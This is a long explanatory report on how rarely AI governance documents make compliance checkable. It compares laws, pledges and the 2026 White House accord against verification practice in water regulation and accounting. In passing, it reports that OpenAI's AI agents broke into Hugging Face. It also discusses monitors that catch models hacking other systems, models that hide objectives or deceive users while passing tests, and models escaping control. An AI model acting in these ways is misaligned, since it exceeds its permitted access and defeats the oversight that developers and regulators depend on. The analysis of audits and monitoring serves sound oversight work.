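# Why AI governance documents rarely specify verification, and how aviation, medicine and finance close the same gap

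## What does it take to check whether a rule has been followed?

AI governance is the body of laws, technical standards, company policies and voluntary pledges that set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international organisations and AI developers have written many such documents. Most describe desired outcomes, such as safe, fair, secure or transparent AI systems, but few describe how an outsider would find out whether a particular developer has achieved them. Verification is the task of checking, using evidence, whether a claim is true or whether someone has met a requirement.

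Before AI, regulators of aircraft, medicines and company accounts started with goals about as broad as those in AI governance documents, and had to turn them into requirements an outsider could check. The terms they use come largely from accounting and product regulation, and can be explained with one example, the requirement that drinking water be safe.

### Rules, and ways of checking them

"Drinking water must be safe" is a principle. It states a goal without saying what anyone must do to meet it. An obligation gives somebody a duty, such as requiring a water utility to keep down the lead in its customers' water. A technical standard supplies the detail that engineers and chemists need, such as which taps to sample. A test is a procedure that somebody carries out on a particular day to get a result, such as 7 micrograms of lead in a litre of water from one kitchen. Real documents mix these.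 A law may open with principles, then set obligations, and require companies to follow a standard that a separate body wrote.

The terms "evaluation" and "audit" overlap. Measuring the lead in a litre of water is an evaluation. In AI, the word usually means measuring what a model or system does, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to the organisations that run the systems. An audit is broader. An independent party systematically examines an organisation's records, practices and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. An evaluation can serve as evidence in an audit, but a low lead reading from one litre does not show that the water utility sampled the right houses.

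Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, made by a body that has checked it. When a higher body recognises an auditor or laboratory as competent and impartial, this is usually called accreditation. An inspection is an on-site examination, typically by an official with a legal power to enter.

### What an auditor needs before starting

Accountants have set out the conditions for this kind of work, which they call an assurance engagement, in some detail. Assurance means justified confidence in a claim, given to people who cannot check it themselves. The international standard ISAE 3000, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), covers engagements on subjects other than past financial figures, such as reports on a company's internal controls or its contribution to sustainable development.

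An engagement under the standard has five elements. The first is the involvement of three parties: the party responsible for the thing under examination, the practitioner who examines it, and the users who will rely on the result. According to *The five elements*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, two of these parties may belong to the same organisation, as when a board wants a check on its own managers. The second element is a subject matter that people can identify and measure consistently. The third is suitable criteria, and the fourth is evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The fifth is a written report with a conclusion.

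The standard is strictest about criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. "Vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify. A practitioner who finds a precondition missing must decline the work unless a law requires it, and even then may not present the result as an ISAE engagement. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the practitioner may report on that part, but may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. An accountant following these rules could not give assurance that a city's water is "safe", but could well report on whether the utility had kept to a numerical limit.

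Practitioners offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a direct opinion that the company complied. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing came to their attention that leads them to believe the company failed to comply. Limited assurance can also take much less work. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must study the relevant internal controls and confirm, by more than asking the staff, that the company has put them into practice. For limited assurance, the practitioner need only consider the process that produced the company's figures, then look harder wherever an error seems likely.

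Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". A subject unfit for reasonable assurance is also unfit for limited assurance, and vice versa. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. Brundage and colleagues propose a comparable four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for audits of AI developers.

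### From five elements to six

ISAE 3000 is written for clients who want the report, so access depends mostly on agreement. The practitioner asks the client for all relevant information and unrestricted access to its people, and can decline the job if the client refuses. A company facing a rule it dislikes has no such reason to cooperate, so the law has to require it to give access. The law often does this in the public sector, and the standard allows for that. An assurance report also ends with a conclusion, and its readers decide what to do about it, but a rule needs consequences for a bad result.

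Adding access and consequence to the accountants' list, and separating the evidence from the method of handling it, gives six elements:

- The criterion is the stated standard, precise enough that two competent checkers would usually agree.
- The evidence is what the checker examines: samples, records, test results or, for a complex system, perhaps a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
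- The method is how the checker obtains and analyses that evidence.
- The checker is a person or body with the competence and independence to do the work.
- Access covers what the checker may see, enter or test, and on whose authority.
- The consequence is what has to happen when the result is bad.

A verifiable obligation is a duty whose text, or a document it is tied to, specifies all six items. The written report is not listed separately because a consequence depends on somebody having delivered a finding.

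### Lead in drinking water

American law on lead in tap water has every element. The criterion is an "action level" of 15 parts per billion, or 15 micrograms per litre, under a rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published in 1991 and summarises in *Lead and Copper Rule*. In October 2024 the EPA issued a new rule that lowers the level to 10. Utilities must comply by November 1, 2027, according to Florida DEP's *Summary of Applicable Schedule Requirements*, a state environment department's guide for utilities. Until then, regulators will continue to assess utilities against 15, according to the engineering consultancy CDM Smith. The American Water Works Association, a utilities' trade body, is challenging the new rule. A federal court was due to hear the case on September 30, 2026, with the Trump administration defending the rule, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to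 Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026), a statement from an environmental group on the same side as the administration. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/2184* (2020) sets a limit of 10 micrograms per litre, which falls to 5 by January 12, 2036.

The American figure is a trigger for the whole utility, not a limit for each house. According to the text of the new rule on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, a utility exceeds the level when the 90th percentile of lead in its tap samples is above 0.010 milligrams per litre. If a utility ranks 100 samples from lowest to highest, the 90th result determines whether it exceeds the level, so ten homes may have any amount of lead without putting the utility over it.

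The evidence is water from customers' taps. According to Montana DEQ's *LCRi FAQ*, the new rule requires utilities to take the first and fifth litres at homes with lead service lines and use the higher result. The first litre has been standing in the tap and nearby plumbing, while the fifth is more likely to have been standing in the service line, the pipe that joins the house to the main.

The regulation lists the analytical techniques it accepts and allows only laboratories certified by the EPA or a state to do the checking. This certification amounts to accreditation in the sense given above. According to the copy of the regulation at FindLaw, a laboratory must analyse trial samples at least once a year by each method for which it seeks certification. Its lead readings must fall within 30 percent of the true value when that value is 5 micrograms per litre or more.

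The U.S. Code gives the EPA's representatives the right to enter a water supplier's premises once they present credentials and a written notice. They may then inspect records, files, processes and controls, and test any feature of the system, according to the matching regulation at FindLaw. States carry out many of the inspections, but the EPA keeps the power to inspect every public water system, according to its *What to Expect During a Public Water System Inspection* (2024).

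The Code of Federal Regulations (1996) also requires a utility that exceeds the action level to run a public education programme. If the utility still exceeds it after treating the water to reduce corrosion, it has to replace lead service lines. The 2024 rule goes further and requires utilities to replace virtually all such lines within about ten years.

Congress required this completeness. Under the statute, as reproduced in EPA's *Safe Drinking Water Act* (2002), a drinking-water regulation must contain accepted methods for quality control and "testing procedures to insure compliance". The agency could not lawfully have set only a numerical limit or simply required water to be "safe".

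### Taking the elements away

Suppose the law required only that drinking water be "safe", without setting a limit for lead. Water with 12 micrograms of lead per litre at every tap passes the American rule that applies in December 2026, would fail it from November 2027, and already exceeds the European limit. A Sierra Club volunteer leader quoted by NRDC says no level of lead is safe, and by that standard the water fails at any date. Each of these is a defensible reading of "safe", and no laboratory could determine which one a utility had to meet.

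If a rule sets a limit on lead in water but doesn't say what evidence to collect, the utility chooses where to sample. Lead gets into water mainly from plumbing, so a utility could truthfully report almost none by sampling at the treatment works. The older American rule allowed a milder version of this. According to CDM Smith, utilities with lead service lines could take half or more of their samples from homes that had copper pipes with lead solder instead. The later rules restrict sampling to homes with lead lines wherever enough of them exist. The same limit of 15 parts per billion can therefore be stricter or looser in practice, depending on which homes are sampled.

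The test method matters because a laboratory whose instrument registers nothing below 20 micrograms will report "none detected" for water at nearly twice the new limit. Results still vary when a rule specifies the method. A certified laboratory may report anything from 7 to 13 micrograms for a trial sample that contains exactly 10, but regulators know the size of that error and can allow for it.

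If the utility can use any laboratory, a low lead reading proves little, because a careless laboratory can report one even when the water is contaminated. The utility also has a motive to keep hiring whichever laboratory finds the least lead. If officials have no right of entry, they see only what the utility sends them, so they can check its arithmetic but not whether the sampled houses really have lead pipes.

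If breaking the rule has no consequence, the other five elements may all work and produce a reading of 40, but the utility can just file the reading while its customers keep drinking the water. A heavy penalty, however, gives the utility more reason to manipulate the sample, so a legislature that raises the penalty without tightening the sampling rules may get lower readings from the same water.

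### Auditability

Even an inspector with full legal powers can check a system or organisation only if it is auditable, meaning that records, access and criteria exist that let an independent party check claims about it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which is the degree to which people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Both help an auditor, but a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. For example, a utility that keeps a full log of its samples and opens it to inspectors is auditable even if it publishes nothing. If it publishes a yearly average but discards the individual results, inspectors can't check that average.

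Organisations seldom have the records needed to check a rule by chance. Verma and colleagues cite the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". The American lead rule, for example, requires utilities to draw up, publish and validate an inventory of their service lines, because nobody can tell whether a utility sampled the right homes without knowing which homes have lead pipes.

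### Binding rules and checkable rules

A rule is binding when a court or regulator may enforce it, and checkable when someone has specified the six elements. A rule can have either property without the other.

Verma and colleagues describe explainability as a key principle underlying the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. But the Act has no specific rules, techniques or enforcement mechanisms for achieving it in an audit. An auditor would have to invent the criterion, and a second auditor might well invent a different one. Lawmakers can fix this kind of gap without writing a longer statute by binding companies to another document that supplies the detail, as the Safe Drinking Water Act does with the EPA's regulations. Vague duties can also be useful, and courts have long applied standards such as "reasonable care" and given them meaning case by case. But a court usually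 does so after the harm and for the parties in front of it, which is of limited help to someone who wants to know today whether a company is complying.

Voluntary rules can be easy to check. Under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard, criteria can come from a contract or an industry association as well as from law, and the practitioner normally gets access by agreement. A company that sells bottled water could pledge, without any legal duty, to keep lead below 5 micrograms per litre, to have an accredited laboratory draw and test bottles every month by a named method, to let the laboratory into the plant unannounced, and to recall any batch that fails. An outsider could check compliance with that pledge more easily than compliance with many statutes. But the company could withdraw the pledge next year and end the laboratory's contract the same day, which a water utility under the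 federal lead rule cannot do.

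## How often do AI governance documents say how compliance will be checked?

Many AI governance documents now call for testing or auditing, but very few also state what result would count as a failure, who may check, what they may see and what happens after a bad result. Two studies from 2026 measure parts of this gap. An accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is an example of it.

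### What the early surveys counted

For several years the standard evidence on AI governance documents was *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), a survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena. It recorded which ethical principles were mentioned in 84 documents from governments, companies, professional bodies and others. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

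The survey measured agreement about values, and also found that the documents differed over what those values meant and how to put them into practice. It did not count how many documents set out a way to check compliance, so its figures can't show how rare verification was in 2019. A guideline that merely praised transparency would have counted the same as one that required a company to give its test results to a regulator.

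Later pledges were more concrete. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful" than the company's current best, and the company itself was best placed to make that comparison.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of the protocols, counted twelve companies that had published one. Anyone can check whether a company has published a protocol, but finding out whether the company follows it requires access to the company.

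### Twenty jurisdictions and 136 provisions

The most detailed count is in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research groups Arcadia Impact and The Future Society. General-purpose AI means models that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. The paper covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. It excludes the United States and China because it studies places without a frontier developer of their own.

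Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills up to July 30, 2026, and found 101 documents within their scope. They worked from the primary texts and usually made one record for each relevant section of a document. Outside experts then checked each jurisdiction's results.

Under the study's coding rule, a provision counts as "evaluation and verification" only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check a specified thing. A duty to hold an annual audit does not count unless the text specifies what the audit examines. This rule is stricter than a search for the word "audit", but far looser than requiring all six elements of a verifiable obligation. A provision that identifies a checker and a subject to check can pass without a criterion, method, right of access or consequence. The total is therefore a generous upper bound on the number of verifiable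 obligations in these documents.

The study counted 136 such provisions in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six of them, or about 4 percent, are in binding law, compared with 22 percent of provisions across all four areas the study covers. The other three areas are risk assessment, prohibitions and incident reporting.

Four of the six binding provisions require an evaluation. One is in the EU AI Act and one is in South Korea's AI law, and Schwab and colleagues describe both as applying to the company that built the model. The third has the European Commission's AI Office itself assess certain systems before they go on the market. The fourth, from a Brazilian judicial council, requires audits of the impact assessments that courts make of their own AI systems. The 130 non-binding provisions are in guidance, strategies and unpassed bills.

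#### What the provisions leave out

Of the 136 provisions in the study, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party to check compliance, with some overlap because certain documents offer a choice. The requirement for independence often comes from older regimes. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates advises the financial firms it licenses to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. Banks already manage other suppliers in much the same way.

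Criteria for passing a check are even rarer. The documents name sixteen kinds of checking, from red-teaming to certification. Safety testing is the most common, with 21 provisions, but the great majority of provisions name only the type of test, with no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure. Some of the tests that matter most for frontier AI hardly appear. Only two provisions call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, such as towards making a weapon. Four call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those come from the Australian state of New South Wales.

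Consequences are also rare. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the most active, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot require changes to them. Another 23 provisions set up institutes, toolkits or reporting cycles but do not require anyone to undergo evaluation.

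The study also found that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, such as outright bans on a particular use of AI, 27 name no mechanism for detecting a breach, a much higher proportion than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans usually belong to regulatory schemes that already have supervisors.

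#### How far to trust the count

The count of six binding provisions probably understates the pressure on companies in some places. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Companies that want to sell generative AI to the Japanese government must also meet testing requirements. New South Wales has issued a circular requiring its own agencies to use its assessment framework.

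The figure of 136 depends partly on document length, because the researchers made one record per section. A long guidance document can add many provisions, while a short statute adds one. Thirteen of Australia's 25 provisions come from New South Wales. The authors say that their counts show where governance text is dense, not where duties are strong. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, not at random, and warn against generalising from them. They also left out defence and nearly all voluntary industry commitments.

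The paper contradicts itself in two places. It lists South Korea's law among the binding duties that apply to developers, but its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. A summary table lists Taiwan as covering evaluation, but the text says it does not. Correcting these errors would not change the totals much.

### Whether an outsider could do the checking

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares the model access needed to produce the evidence accepted under a governance document with the access that independent evaluators usually get, and calls the difference the "audit gap". Its 21-row inventory covers 17 instruments that 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened after 2019, plus four comparators, including a vetoed Californian bill and the AI companies' voluntary frameworks.

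Each row is coloured by how far independent evaluators can check its claims. Green means they can do so routinely with the access they already have. Amber means they could do so in part, or under special arrangements for controlled access. Red means checking would take a kind of access that outside evaluators do not have at any scale. Of the seven cases treated as representative, none is fully green. Five are amber, including the EU AI Act, South Korea's law and a 2019 recommendation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, is red. Singapore's AI Verify has the best rating, part green and part amber.

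This position paper is weaker evidence than the twenty-jurisdiction mapping. Its two authors, both at Lexsi Labs, argue that regulators should ask for evidence from inside models as well as from their behaviour. They acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, because someone has to decide what access an independent evaluator ought to expect. They based that standard on the 2024 and 2025 voluntary agreements between AI developers and four evaluation groups, and left out one-off arrangements. They report that the overall result holds under plausible changes to the disputed rows.

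Some of the colours are hard to derive from the stated rule. The table lists the OECD recommendation and the Council of Europe's AI convention as assuming only behavioural access, which means putting inputs into a model and studying what comes out. Evaluators already have that access, so both rows should be green, but both are amber. The authors were probably also weighing broader safety claims that behavioural tests can't settle, but a second coder with only the table might well choose differently. The colours are also a poor guide to how much a document specifies, since a brief recommendation from 2019 and the far more detailed EU AI Act have the same colour.

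### AI Verify

Schwab and colleagues rate Singapore highest because of AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with accompanying software. This reason is easier to assess than the colours. AI Verify links each principle to tests and a questionnaire. For fairness, a company might compare its system's error rates for different groups of people, then answer questions about how it built the system and record its evidence. Schwab and colleagues add that AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks. Someone else with access to the same system could repeat such tests and see whether the results match.

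AI Verify supplies two elements that most documents lack, a method and a description of the evidence, but does much less on the other four. It doesn't require companies to run the tests, let outsiders run them or act on poor results. Singapore has proposed a baseline set of safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers, but so far the only firm commitment in its published material is that the government itself will test frontier models.

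The half that Seth and Sankarapu mark amber concerns claims that a system has no hidden objectives and does not deceive its users. AI Verify's tests don't establish whether these claims are true, because a model with a hidden objective can give the same test answers as a model without one.

### The White House accord, read against the six elements

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages holds the signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

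The remaining page describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also make sure models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

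The accord had no dates. The White House published dates on December 3, after its AI task force met the six companies, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The table sorts the reported terms by element.

| Element | Accord, September 29, 2026 | Deadlines, December 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Controls should work as intended | Each company to have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027 |
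| Evidence | None reported | None reported |
| Method | None reported | None reported |
| Checker | An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator | Team formed and auditor hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Access | None reported | None reported |
| Consequence | Board committee ensures that the company fixes problems | Companies aim to hold a committee meeting by January 31, 2027 |

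The accord is more specific about checking than most of the documents in the twenty-jurisdiction study. It names an auditor and specifies what the auditor should examine, so it would meet the study's coding rule if the study covered American documents and voluntary pledges. But an auditor would soon have difficulty working from these terms alone.

The main difficulty is defining when a control "works", which depends on what it is supposed to catch and how often it may miss. Suppose a company monitors its models for attempts to break into outside systems. An auditor could stage a hundred such attempts and find that the monitor caught 93, but could not judge whether that was enough unless somebody had set a minimum. Under the December terms, each company sets its own minimum, so the same score could pass at one company and fail at another. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to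 develop standards and best practices, which may produce a common minimum.

The order of the deadlines makes this worse. Each company has to hire its auditor by December 31, a month before its internal standards are due. The roadmap for the technical controls only has to be announced by that same date, so some of what the auditor is meant to assess may not exist yet. An accountant bound by ISAE 3000 would have to decline the job until suitable criteria existed. If the auditor spent January helping to write the standards, it would then be judging the company by rules it had helped to draft.

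Neither Mascellino nor Stan reports any qualification the auditor must hold. An accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a small research group could fit the phrase "auditor or evaluator". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks of the White House deal, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair, since even a laboratory testing American tap water for lead needs certification.

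Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31 and still have no audit report a year later. The contract would also have to specify what the auditor may see, from the model's internal workings to the company's records of past incidents. A company that dislikes an auditor's requests can negotiate a narrower scope or look for another auditor.

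The reports go to a committee of the company's own board. This is a legitimate form of assurance, but the reported terms do not require the company to show the findings to the government or the public. Outsiders can only partly check whether companies meet the deadlines, because companies must announce their roadmaps but have no stated duty to name the auditors they commit to hire.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which might eventually read the audits as an outside party. The accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

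### A review that outsiders cannot examine

The federal government has a separate framework for reviewing frontier AI systems under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of June 2, 2026. The order provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A method therefore appears to exist, but the public cannot read it. Participation is voluntary.

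On September 9, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the White House AI framework. The letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

The framework may be stronger than the accord on criterion, method and evidence. Government reviewers with early access to a model and a fixed set of tests could do better on all three than any voluntary auditor. There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since developers could train their models to pass a published test, and the details of a test for weapons knowledge might help somebody build a weapon. But these reasons apply much more to the test questions than to the rest of the framework, so the government could keep the questions classified and still publish who conducts the review, which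 risks it covers and what happens when a model does badly.

ISAE 3000 requires that the people who rely on a report can find out what criteria the practitioner used. Officials inside the process can find out the criteria and may get real assurance from the review. Members of Congress without clearance, customers and foreign governments can't, so if the administration announces that a model has been through the review, they will have no way to tell how demanding the review was.

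## What do binding frontier AI laws require anyone to verify?

Binding laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require the largest developers of frontier AI to write down how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires an independent audit of whether a developer complies. Those audits start in 2028 and will mostly measure each company against a policy it wrote itself. Under a bill in the US Congress, licensed outsiders would also judge whether the policy is good enough.

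### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in that case, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model responds). The framework must address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which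 the model helps to make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

The statute fixes the topics but leaves the content to the developer, so the developer largely sets its own criterion. For example, it must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it decides where they lie.

The evidence also comes from the company. With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose whether and how much it used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require it to use any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the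 incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the campaign group Transparency Coalition, credits the attack with making the world aware that frontier models need safeguards. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report a break-in like that only if it hurt someone, did catastrophic damage, or involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

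SB 53 does not require anyone to audit a developer. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the statute gives it no power to enter a company, test a model or demand the full assessment that a developer has summarized. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, but the statute gives no official an express right to read it. The attorney general can investigate and sue under general powers, but first needs a reason to suspect a breach.

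That reason will probably come from an employee. The law protects staff who tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who reports the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

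#### How California is putting the law into practice

SB 53 gives officials documents to read and a rule against false statements to enforce, but no routine way to compare the documents with what happens inside the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law trusts companies to design their own safeguards and "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The statute supports the first claim much better than the second.

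The report also treats several basic choices for California as still open a year after the law passed: which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incoming information about incidents. It says the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It defends the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, which the law regulates, so their closeness to the subject is useful but also a reason for some caution.

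The public has little official evidence yet. The office's first annual report on incidents is due from January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

Critics are right that the text of SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. This is one reason Seth and Sankarapu gave it their worst rating. The law firm Cooley (2026) contrasts the newer Illinois audits with rules that rely on developers' own documents and "self-reported compliance". SB 53 still does more than a voluntary pledge, because a company that breaks a published promise can end up in court, but only if someone discovers the breach.

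#### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it to follow SB 53's template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference for verification is the reporting deadline. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline gets evidence to officials while it is fresh, but the developer still decides whether an incident has happened. New York does not require independent audits either.

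### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, follows the same template but also requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out the audit terms in full, and the main ones match those in Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed law, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

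The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the section of the Act on frameworks. That section requires a framework that covers the ten topics, so the auditor can check whether any are missing. It also requires transparency reports with specified contents and regular summaries for the state. These standards come from outside the company, but they mostly concern paperwork. For safety itself, the section requires the developer to "implement" and "comply with" its own framework, so the auditor has to judge the developer against its own thresholds and promises.

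The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. It must also explain the audit method, disclose conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so an auditor who finds that a developer skipped one of forty promised tests will have to decide whether the omission is material and whether the developer still substantially complied.

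The Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" for their method. Such standards exist for company accounts, but no comparable set exists for frontier AI. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

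The auditor gets all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The text does not mention staff interviews or direct use of the models, so an auditor who wants either would have to argue that "materials" covers them. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them to a version "with redactions". The developer makes the redactions and has to describe and justify them, but state officials may still know less about a failed audit than the developer's board does.

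The text requires the developer to hire an auditor every year but, like the White House accord, sets no deadline for the report. It also doesn't require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and breaking the framework counts as a violation, so an unfavorable report could at least serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

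Other states are working on rules for AI auditors. According to Transparency Coalition, California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 has a legislative commission study how to license auditors. California will still not require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois does, but it has no licence for AI auditors.

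### Why a company can pass by promising little

An audit against a company's own policy checks whether the company did what it said it would. A company can do well on that audit and still do badly on an audit against an outside standard, which checks whether what it did was good enough.

Two imaginary developers release equally dangerous models. The first has promised to have outside biologists test every model before release, and to hold back any model that raises a beginner's success rate at a hazardous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. It rushes its model out two days before the results arrive. The second has promised that its staff will review biological risks "where appropriate", and that it will hold back only a model that can produce a weapon without human help. It releases its model after a short meeting, without testing it.

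An Illinois auditor would have to report the first company's deviation, and the company could then face a fine. The auditor could well find that the second company complied, because it has a framework, a threshold and a record of the meeting. The first company knows much more about its model and took more care, yet its lawyers would have good reason to recommend a vaguer promise next year.

A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. SB 53 and SB 315 both require it to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and neither statute requires the developer to publish the change before making it. By contrast, an American water utility cannot raise the action level for lead after seeing its own samples.

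An audit against a company's own policy is still useful, particularly where the policy is ambitious. Developers know more than legislators about which tests are worth running. Specific promises also make good audit criteria, because two auditors will usually agree on whether a test took place before a release. An obviously empty framework may embarrass the company, since customers, employees and journalists can compare published frameworks. A prosecutor could also argue that such a framework does not "describe" an approach at all. But readers learn little from a clean audit report unless they have also read the policy.

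### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and the evaluation must include documented attempts to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Developers don't set these standards themselves, but an auditor has little to measure against when the standard is "state of the art".

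The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Developers can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Those that don't sign have to show compliance by other adequate means.

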